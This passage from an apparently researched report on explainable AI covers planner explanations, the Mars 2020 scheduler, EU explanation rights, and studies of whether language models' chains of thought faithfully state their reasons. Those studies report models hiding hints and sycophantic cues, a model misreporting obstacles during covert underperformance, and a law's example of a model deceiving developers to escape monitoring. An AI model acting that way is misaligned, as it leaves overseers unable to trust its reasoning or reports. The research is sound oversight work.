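The scores did not differ significantly. People with the language model asked half as many questions, but each question could trigger several queries to the explanation program. The program ran about 42 queries per person for this group. These people rated the explanations significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier.

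Fouilhé and colleagues take the study as evidence that the language model performed better. They point out that people who asked it more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), which was not true of people who used the templates. This is weak support, because more motivated people may both ask more questions and score higher. The clearest finding is that the language model made explanations more pleasant to use without measurably improving the result.

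The study also did not measure the accuracy of the language model's summarized explanations, which the researchers left outside the scope of the paper. They did check 100 of its translations of users' questions and found 91 correct. Errors would do the most harm in the summaries, which had to cover up to 224 conflicts. A template repeats whatever conflict the program found, but a language model can summarize the same conflict in a fluent sentence that names the wrong goal, and the user would probably still rate it as helpful. The study had no group without explanations because an earlier study had found conflict explanations better than none. It used a single planning problem, so the language model might help more on others.

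### The Mars 2020 scheduler and Crosscheck

NASA's Perseverance rover, part of the Mars 2020 mission, provides a rare example of explainable scheduling in daily use. A program on Earth called Copilot has helped to schedule the rover's activities since it landed in February 2021. A version of the same algorithm has run on the rover itself since 5 October 2023. Both are schedulers, like the hospital's theatre tool, but besides timing the activities that scientists supply, they add actions of their own, such as waking the computer and heating the motors. (The language model that has planned some of the rover's drives is a separate system.)

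The scheduler has to run on a slow computer that it shares with other software. It therefore places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves one after placing it. Parjan and Gaines (*In OBP We Trust*) acknowledge that this makes it less able to find the best schedule. An important activity may take a slot that a less important one needed, even if both would have fitted in a different arrangement.

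The Mars 2020 rover's scheduler leaves out activities that do not fit. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that finds the reason in two stages.

First, Crosscheck finds the point at which the activity stopped fitting. Suppose the activity is fortieth in order of priority. Crosscheck runs the scheduler with only the top 20 activities and this one. If the activity fits, Crosscheck tries again with the top 30, and otherwise with the top ten. It keeps halving the range until it finds the earliest point at which the activity doesn't fit. The planners then know which activities are worth changing, because those that the scheduler places after that point made no difference.

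Second, Crosscheck finds the constraints responsible. It works out when each constraint would allow the activity to run, then looks for the smallest group of constraints with no time in common. It tests single constraints first, then pairs, then groups of three. With *n* constraints this can take on the order of *n*2ⁿ steps, but in realistic plans the conflicting group never had more than three members. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an activity had to start within a set window and also depended on another activity, and no time satisfied both constraints. The scientists could widen the window or change the other activity so that the scheduler would place it at a different time.

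Some failures have no single cause. If an activity would drain the battery too far, Crosscheck lists everything that used energy beforehand, starting with whatever used the most. The 2020 version of this list could mislead because it included energy use from before the battery was last full, which could not have contributed to the failure. Agrawal and colleagues planned to correct this.

Crosscheck identifies the cause of a failure, not just a justification for it, because it reruns the scheduler that made the decision. Debrief did the same with its simulated pilot. The method works better for Crosscheck because the scheduler does not learn and makes its decisions in a fixed order. A general planner that searches through millions of states has no such order for a user to follow. The mission accepted a less capable scheduler because the rover's computer is slow, and this also made the scheduler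 easier to explain.

The evidence on how operators used Crosscheck is thin. Agrawal and colleagues held weekly sessions before the landing in which the mission's science planners built plans and diagnosed failures. They report that the planners could usually tell what to change just by reading Crosscheck's notes. Some of the terms were unfamiliar to people without a background in scheduling, and new users would need training. The paper gives no figures and no comparison with diagnosing failures unaided. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) still lists Crosscheck among the mission's tools four years after landing, but does not report how often operators consult it.

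Explaining Copilot's schedule also does not fully explain what the rover did. The onboard scheduler replans about 16 times per Martian day on average as activities finish early or late, so its schedule can differ greatly from the one on Earth. The rover does not have enough spare bandwidth to send back a full record of its decisions. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that engineers instead get a full trace by rerunning the flight code on Earth from the conditions the rover reported at the start of a scheduling run.

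*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the onboard scheduler had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days. Anomalies had never forced the mission to return to its old way of operating. Operators clearly came to trust the scheduler, but explanations were only part of the reason. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) says that trust came once operators were used to the constraints, developers had validated their model and the mission was saving time and energy. Operators could then see that "this thing works and it's better than what we had before".

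The mission at first added constraints that kept activities in the order the operators had planned, giving up some efficiency to make the rover's behaviour predictable. This resembles choosing an explicable plan. The mission also created a temporary role for an expert on the scheduler, who worked alongside the operators for about six months and supplied many of the explanations that the software did not. More than 150 staff took part in training sessions.

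### Which classifier standards transfer to planners

Faithfulness also applies to explanations of plans, but these can be faithful to the planning model or to the search. Krarup's comparisons are faithful only to the model, while Crosscheck also reflects how the scheduler reached its decision. A nurse who wants to know whether a different theatre schedule would be worse needs an explanation faithful to the model, while an engineer who wants to know why the scheduler missed a better schedule needs one faithful to the search. Any requirement that planners give faithful explanations should specify which kind of faithfulness is required.

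The standard of accuracy can also be higher than for classifiers. A program can check, action by action, the claim that setting up a shelf later delays a delivery by 7.5 minutes in a particular plan, so Rudin's objection to simplified explanations does not apply to it. There is no good reason to accept an approximate explanation from a planner when an exact one is available. An agent that has learned its behaviour by trial and error usually has no written model to check an explanation against.

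Brevity is a less reliable standard for explaining plans than for explaining classifiers, where researchers generally prefer explanations with few features and counterfactuals with small changes. The tucked arm example shows that the shortest true explanation of a plan may no longer hold once the user learns one more true fact. That may be acceptable for a single decision about a robot, but someone who works with the robot every day will keep learning about it, and the longer explanation would serve them better.

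Feature attribution does not transfer to planners, and neither does the expectation that every question gets an answer. LIME and SHAP always produce an output, usually in predictable time. A planner may search for an alternative plan for hours without finding one, and that failure does not prove that none exists. Users need to know whether the planner has proved that there is no alternative or has only failed to find one in, say, ten minutes, because the two results justify very different decisions in a hospital. A deadline for explanations is reasonable for a classifier, but for a planner it would have to allow the answer that no alternative was found in the time available.

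The methods for testing explanations on people need the least change for planners. Fouilhé and colleagues' results show why evaluators should measure satisfaction separately from performance, as DARPA's evaluators planned to do for learned systems.

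## 2018 to 2026: Which systems laws and technical standards cover

A legal duty to explain can apply to planners even though feature attribution does not suit them, because a law can require an explanation without prescribing how to produce it. EU data-protection law applies to automated decisions about people, whatever technique the software uses. The EU's AI Act applies only to systems that count as AI, so its right to an explanation depends partly on how the software works.

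The scope of explainability laws and standards matters to someone whose loan application a bank refuses. The bank may have used a neural network, a simple statistical formula or a table of points that an employee wrote by hand, and the applicant usually cannot tell which.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Articles 13 to 15 also require the organization to provide "meaningful information about the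 logic involved".

The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in a recital, part of its non-binding introduction, so lawyers disputed whether a right to explanation existed when Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars also doubted such a right would be effective, since the rule covers only "solely" automated decisions. A bank might escape it by having an employee confirm each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

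The Court settled the dispute over explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. It did not explain why she had nevertheless been assessed as a bad risk for the contract.

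An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's explanation.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company thinks the information includes trade secrets, it must give them to the data-protection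 authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A plausible account of how credit scores generally work would not be enough, and the Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the procedure behind the result that had counted against CK. The Court suggested an explanation that is close to a counterfactual. A full trace like those MYCIN or Soar can produce would be faithful but not intelligible enough on its own.

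The judgment contains no mention of machine learning, and none of this depends on it. The company did not reveal its method, but the expert's list suggests a simple table of points, with a value for each range of each factor. A symbolic planner can meet all three of the GDPR's tests, which are whether the organization used personal data, whether it decided by automated means and how seriously the decision affected the person.

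The Court's suggested explanation works less well for a planner or scheduler than for a credit score. Suppose the hospital's theatre scheduler postpones a patient's operation for two months, nobody reviews the decision, and the delay is serious enough for Article 22 to apply. Different data about this patient might not have changed the result, because the delay came from other patients' operations and the available theatre hours. A useful explanation might therefore need information about those other patients. The Court's procedure for trade secrets also covers other people's data, so an authority or court would have to decide how much to disclose. The hospital might avoid this by explaining the conflict without identifying the patients, for example by saying that more urgent operations had already filled the available hours.

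The right also belongs only to the person the decision is about. The ward manager who wants to know why the logistics agent let the infusion sets run out has no claim under the GDPR. (The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were still under negotiation when the AI Act's own amendments took effect in July 2026.)

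### From a list of techniques to a test of inference

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by listing techniques. According to Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), software counted as AI if its developers had used at least one of them and it could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives. The list covered machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems; and statistical approaches, including search and optimization. A symbolic planner and a statistical credit score would both have counted.

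The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has no such list. It defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system may learn while in use, but does not have to. Under Recital 12, the techniques that make inference possible include machine learning and methods that reason from knowledge people have encoded or from a symbolic description of the task. The recital excludes systems that use only rules written by people to carry out operations automatically.

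Most of the difficult cases depend on what "infers" means. People wrote all of MYCIN's rules, but the program worked out its conclusion about each patient. Likewise, a planner's designers specify what each action does, and the program finds the plan. Both seem to infer in the ordinary sense of the word. But a payroll program also works out results that nobody wrote down in advance, and hardly anyone would call that inference.

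### What the Commission counts as AI

The European Commission tried to resolve such cases in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Paragraph 39 classifies expert systems, symbolic reasoning, and search and optimization methods as AI, and gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example, so MYCIN qualifies. However, paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" as typical of software that cannot handle complex situations. The two paragraphs are compatible only if some medical expert systems are AI and others are not, and the Commission does not explain how to tell them apart.

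Later paragraphs describe systems that can infer "in a narrow manner" but may still fall outside the definition. Two of these exclusions affect planners and credit scores.

Paragraph 48 excludes classical heuristics, which are experience-based methods for finding approximate solutions efficiently. Its example is a chess program that uses minimax, which means it looks several moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and scores the resulting positions with a formula. The Commission excludes such a program because it applies predefined rules and does not learn from data.

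That reason would also exclude the expert systems in paragraph 39, so it cannot separate the two groups. The use of search cannot separate them either, since paragraph 39 includes search methods. Approximation might, but then a planner that guarantees the best plan would count as AI and one that only finds a good plan would not, even when both search the same model. Perhaps the best distinction, which the guidelines do not mention, is that a chess program plays one game, whereas a general planner can accept a model of a new task.

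A symbolic planner probably still counts as AI, because it searches a symbolic representation of the task, which is almost exactly what recital 12 describes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the Act, supports this reading. It adds a list of technologies used to specify which systems an outside assessment body is competent to assess. One entry covers AI systems "based on symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems", together with those based on search and optimization. Agentic AI is listed separately, under emerging technologies. The list does not establish that every search program is AI, but it would make little sense if none were.

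It is less certain whether the Act covers simpler schedulers. A European version of the Mars 2020 scheduler, which places activities in order of priority and never moves them, would fit the description of a classical heuristic fairly well. The theatre scheduler, which uses a general solver to reason from stated conditions, is closer to what paragraph 39 describes. A developer who wanted to avoid the Act would have a reason to call almost any planner a heuristic.

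### Whether a simple credit score is AI

In credit scoring, logistic regression multiplies each of an applicant's details by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into the probability that the applicant will not repay. It learns the weights from past cases, so it is a learned classifier, though one of the simplest. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) reports that credit scores mostly use logistic regression, decision trees and other traditional techniques. How much of the industry the Act covers therefore depends on whether these techniques count as AI.

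Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression in credit scoring had delayed the guidelines. Paragraph 42 of the final text excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimization, or to speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This wording could exclude logistic regression itself or only systems that help with such calculations.

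*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the Irish civil-liberties group ICCL, argues for the narrower exclusion. ICCL points to paragraph 45, which distinguishes improving a system's computational performance from adjusting how it makes decisions. A bank that uses logistic regression to decide who gets a loan is doing the second. ICCL also objects to the Commission's suggestion that long-established use indicates a method is only basic data processing. A method's age should indeed be irrelevant, because applicants need an explanation whether the formula is old or new.

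The narrower exclusion also fits the rest of the Act better, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. If logistic regression never counted as AI, that entry would leave out many of the systems it most obviously describes. But some in the financial industry read paragraph 42 as a general exclusion, and the paragraph is written badly enough to support that reading.

The following classifications seem the most likely:

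| System | AI under the Act? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit points table that people wrote by hand | Probably not | People set every rule, and the software only adds up points |
| Credit score from logistic regression | Disputed, but probably yes | It learns weights from data and uses them to assess people |
| Credit score from a neural network | Yes | It uses machine learning |
| MYCIN | Yes | It draws conclusions from encoded expert knowledge |
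| General symbolic planner | Probably yes | It searches a symbolic representation of the task |
| Minimax chess program | No, according to the guidelines | The Commission treats it as a classical heuristic |

The European Commission says that its guidelines are not binding, that nobody should apply the definition mechanically and that only the Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. It also expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so a planner does not have to be explainable just because it counts as AI.

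### Who can use Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), legislators added it late in the drafting. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, sets these conditions:

- A deployer, meaning an organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, has made a decision about the person on the basis of the system's output.
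- The system is high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education or credit assessment. The right does not cover critical infrastructure, which is also in the annex.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers this harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then ask the deployer, not the company that built the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision, and for the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will mainly be used where a human decided with the help of an AI system and the GDPR does not apply.

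A bank could satisfy at least part of Article 86 by saying that an employee made the decision, that the score was one of three considerations and that the main reason was low income. It could give this explanation for any kind of system, because the text does not clearly require an account of how the model arrived at the score. This makes Article 86 easy to extend to planners, but the explanation may leave out what the applicant most wants to dispute. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* therefore argues for a broad reading of "explanation" and for what it calls justifiable AI, having found that methods for generating explanations are inadequate for credit scoring.

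The restriction to Annex III excludes some obvious cases. If the hospital's classifier is high-risk because it is a medical device, it falls under a different annex, and the patient in bed 12 cannot use Article 86 to ask why it flagged them, though Annex III does cover systems for triaging emergency patients. The theatre scheduler probably counts as AI, but scheduling operations is not a listed use. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that even a system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs a narrow procedural task or improves the result of work that a human has already completed.

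If a bank uses a handwritten points table to refuse someone credit, that person may have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because the table is probably not AI. The GDPR's right may not apply either if an employee gave the case real consideration. For consumer loans, a separate EU directive that took effect in November 2026 fills much of this gap by requiring an explanation whenever automated processing of personal data was part of the credit assessment. Like the GDPR, the directive applies whatever technique is used, which fits the view that duties should depend on the decision rather than the type of software.

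### When Article 86 takes effect

Under *Article 113*, the AI Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, with no exception for Article 86. But the 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 has therefore applied since August to decisions that use high-risk systems, although the Act does not yet classify any system as high-risk.

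While the amendment was still a proposal, the European Commission told member states in a presentation, *Omnibus VII* (2025), that provisions such as Article 86 may already apply but "do not yet have practical effect", because nobody is yet subject to them. The proposed timetable was more flexible than the final one, but the reasoning still holds because the final law postpones the same classification rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that the practical reach of the Article 86 right depends on the high-risk timetable. No court has ruled on the point. A claimant could argue that a system listed in Annex III is already high-risk, but on the present text that argument would probably fail.

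Many people will have to wait longer for an explanation. Under Article 111, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the Act will apply to operators of a high-risk system already on the market before the rules take effect only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. On this wording, a bank that introduced a credit model in 2026 and never significantly changed it would not owe its customers an explanation under Article 86 in 2028, or possibly ever. The GDPR has no such exemption, so for now it gives people in the EU the more useful right.

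### What developers of general-purpose models must disclose

The Act's rules on general-purpose models, set out in Chapter V, have applied since August 2025. National Law Review notes that the 2026 amendment did not postpone them. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports that enforcement began in August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

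Chapter V generally requires developers to document how they designed, trained and tested a model, and to tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limitations. The documentation must include the reasons for important design choices and what the developers designed the model to optimize. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

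A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Developers who follow its safety and security chapter send the EU's AI Office a report that describes how they intend the model to behave and explains why they consider its risks acceptable. The European Parliament and Council note that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance with the Act, although developers can rely on codes that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

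These duties require developers to explain how they built the model and justify releasing it, but nobody has to explain why the model gave a particular answer. The rules are also of limited use for detecting bad aims, because a record of what developers trained a model to optimize does not establish what aims, if any, it acquired. If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on a general-purpose model, Article 86 can apply to that system's decisions, but a person with a complaint would still have to ask the bank for an explanation.

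California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, takes a similar approach. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This requirement comes closer to addressing a model's aims than anything in the GDPR or Article 86, but the developer only has to report what the model did and doesn't have to explain why.

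The two laws differ in how far their coverage depends on a system having learned from data. California's applies to foundation models, which it defines as trained on a broad data set. An AGI built mainly from handwritten knowledge, on an architecture like Soar, could fall outside it however capable the system was. The EU's law defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform and mentions training on large amounts of data only as one possibility. The Commission can also place a model in the most heavily regulated group because of its capabilities, even if its training used less computation than the threshold. Neither law requires an AGI to be explainable, though some proposals would.

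### Three technical documents

Three widely used documents on explainability and transparency, none binding in itself, are also not limited to learned systems. ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 is a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies. IEEE 7001-2021 is an engineering association's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. NIST, the US standards agency, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021.

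| Document | What it covers | Does it assume learning? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Ways to meet different people's explainability objectives over a system's life | No, though its title names machine learning models as well as AI systems |
| IEEE 7001 | Measurable levels of transparency for systems that make decisions with some independence | No |
| NIST's four principles | Properties that explanations, and the systems giving them, should have | No, though many of its example methods are for learned models |

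The ISO document uses the vocabulary of an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 22989. The European Commission notes that this standard defines inference as reasoning from known premises, which can be facts, rules or raw data. A symbolic planner therefore fits this definition. However, most research on explainability methods since 2016 has concerned learned models.

IEEE 7001 is the easiest of the three to apply to robots. It sets separate scales, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal cases. At level 3 for users, a person can ask the system to briefly explain its most recent activity, much as Koeman and colleagues' "Why did you do that?" button allows. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Debrief could provide something like the level 3 explanation for a simulated pilot. Explaining recent activity would help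 less with the ward's logistics agent, because the email it misread on Friday may have caused Tuesday's shortage.

Under NIST's four principles, a system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs, its users should be able to understand these explanations, the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The second and third resemble Swartout and Moore's 1993 criteria of understandability and fidelity. The fourth needs some adaptation for planners, which often have no measure of confidence. A planner could meet it by reporting whether it has proved that no plan exists or has only run out of time.

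## 2022 to 2026: The stated reasons and internal workings of language models

NIST's principle that explanations should be faithful is the hardest of its four to check for a language model. A language model will answer "why did you say that?" about almost anything it has written, in fluent English and without extra software, whereas MYCIN could answer only the questions its designers expected. But the model generates this answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, like all its text, and nothing in that process ensures that the answer matches what caused the earlier output.

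An explanation of a language model's behaviour can come from the model's stated reasons or from its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. LIME and SHAP only compare inputs with outputs, so they use neither.

### Reasons before and after the answer

Models can state reasons before or after they answer. The reasoning a model writes before it answers is called the chain of thought. In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that models solve problems much better when they write out the intermediate steps. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that this work and its successors were mainly about performance, not faithfulness. The chain of thought, like MYCIN's debugging command, was therefore not originally meant as an explanation. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought unprompted.

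A user can also ask the model for its reasons after it has answered, but an explanation written then cannot have influenced the answer. The chain of thought is part of the model's input while it produces the answer, so it can influence the answer, and there is more reason to think it is faithful.

### The hint test

Nobody knows a language model's real reasons for most of its answers, so researchers plant one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions in four steps:

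1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If it switches to that option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

Young credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. They found that models were swayed by suggested answers, or by a pattern in the position of the correct answers, but never mentioned either in their written reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint had influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

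Training models to reason seems to make them more likely to describe what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used a different set of cues and found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without this training.

Young's 2026 results are higher still. Across all 12 models, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 influenced answers, but this ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. Size hardly predicted the result. The type of hint mattered more:

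| Type of hint | What the prompt adds | Influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag attached to the question lists this option as correct | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% |

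The chains of thought disclosed hints that involved breaking rules most often and social pressure least often. This is a drawback in hospitals, where a model is more likely to encounter a consultant's opinion than an answer obtained without authorization.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39, 59 and 75 per cent in the three studies. Young suggests that the newest figure is higher than Anthropic's because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the developer may have updated the model. The choice of judge can change the result considerably. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 68.3 per cent with a single judge and 98.9 per cent with a keyword search backed by a panel of three judges. A rule that required a model's reasoning to be 80 per cent faithful would mean little unless it also specified the hints and the judge.

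People often see only a model's final answer, which reveals much less than its chain of thought. In Young's study, words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognize internally. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to choose an option, not to give reasons.

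Researchers have since made the test stricter. *CRoS* (2026), which describes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so an error is more clearly caused by the hint. The questions are also open-ended, which makes the model unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

### Influences that arrive through tools

The usual hint test puts the hint in the user's message, but an agent also reads emails, files and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, varied where the hint appeared. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Either the user's message or a tool's output contains evidence of the user's politics, presented as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. For answers that followed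 the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models stated this less often when the same text came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. All 15 also stated this less often when they had to infer the preference. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, although Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue.

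These results matter more than Young's for the ward's logistics agent because it gets most of its information through tools. If it cancels an order because of something in a supplier's email, its chain of thought is less likely to include that reason than if the manager had given it directly.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), one sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Stated reasons can be false as well as incomplete. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI found a model misreporting obstacles in its own work.

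### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A model's computation is spread across many components, so any account of it in a few sentences leaves things out.

The researchers collected chains of thought that had failed the hint test by omitting the hint, and replaced each one with three dots. If the model then changed its answer, the written reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent for one small model. The researchers also generated many chains of thought for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains would mention it rose to almost 90 per cent for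 one model but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. Generating more chains made little difference when the hint was a tag or visual mark.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still contain reasoning that the model used. But users normally read one chain of thought, not 16. A partial account may help an engineer, but if it omits the deciding factor, it is of little use to a patient contesting a decision.

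### Predicting behaviour from stated reasons

Stated reasons do better in tests of what a reader can learn from them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and recorded each answer and explanation. Five other language models then predicted how the first model would answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

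gain = (*A*ₑ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Here *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*ₑ is their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

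Mayne and colleagues found little evidence overall that explanations like this conceal bias. When models predicted people's incomes, for example, their explanations were more likely to mislead if two people differed in education or occupation than if they differed in sex, race or age. They conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant information.

This is the best evidence for relying on stated reasons. It supports using them as clues, but not accepting any one of them as the reason for a decision, because the misleading explanations read just as well as the others.

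### Whether models can detect their own internal states

Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly on two small models in *Would this change your answer?* and found no sign of it. They trained each model to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and trained the other model on the same data. The other model predicted the changes just as well. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be correct, but a regulator could not assume from either that asking the model is better than asking an expert who has studied it.

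Other experiments test whether a model can detect changes that researchers make to its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the method with the concept of capital letters. The researchers record the model's activations while it reads text in capitals and subtract its activations for a control text. They tell the model that they may inject a "thought", add the difference to its activations, and ask whether it notices anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In the example with capital letters, the model reported the injection immediately, which implies that it detected the change internally and didn't infer it from text it wrote after the injection.

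The ability varies with the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports tests of Google's Gemma 3 27B on 500 concepts. The model detected 242 of them at least 32 per cent of the time and the other 258 less often.

Whether a model reports changes to its internal states also depends on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally reported an injection in only 0.3 per cent of cases. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the figure rose to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when its answer was no, the model's activations contained clear signs that it had detected an injection, but these signs faded in the last few layers.

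These experiments are good evidence that models can sometimes report on their internal states. But detecting an unusual concept is much easier than identifying which of many ordinary influences decided an answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' result also means that a model's denial is weak evidence. If a bank's model denies that an applicant's postcode played a part in a decision, the bank should not treat the denial as conclusive.

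### How researchers build an attribution graph

Instead of asking a model for its reasons, researchers can examine its activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

Researchers at Anthropic have developed a method that breaks this activity into more interpretable parts and traces how they affect each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how it works:

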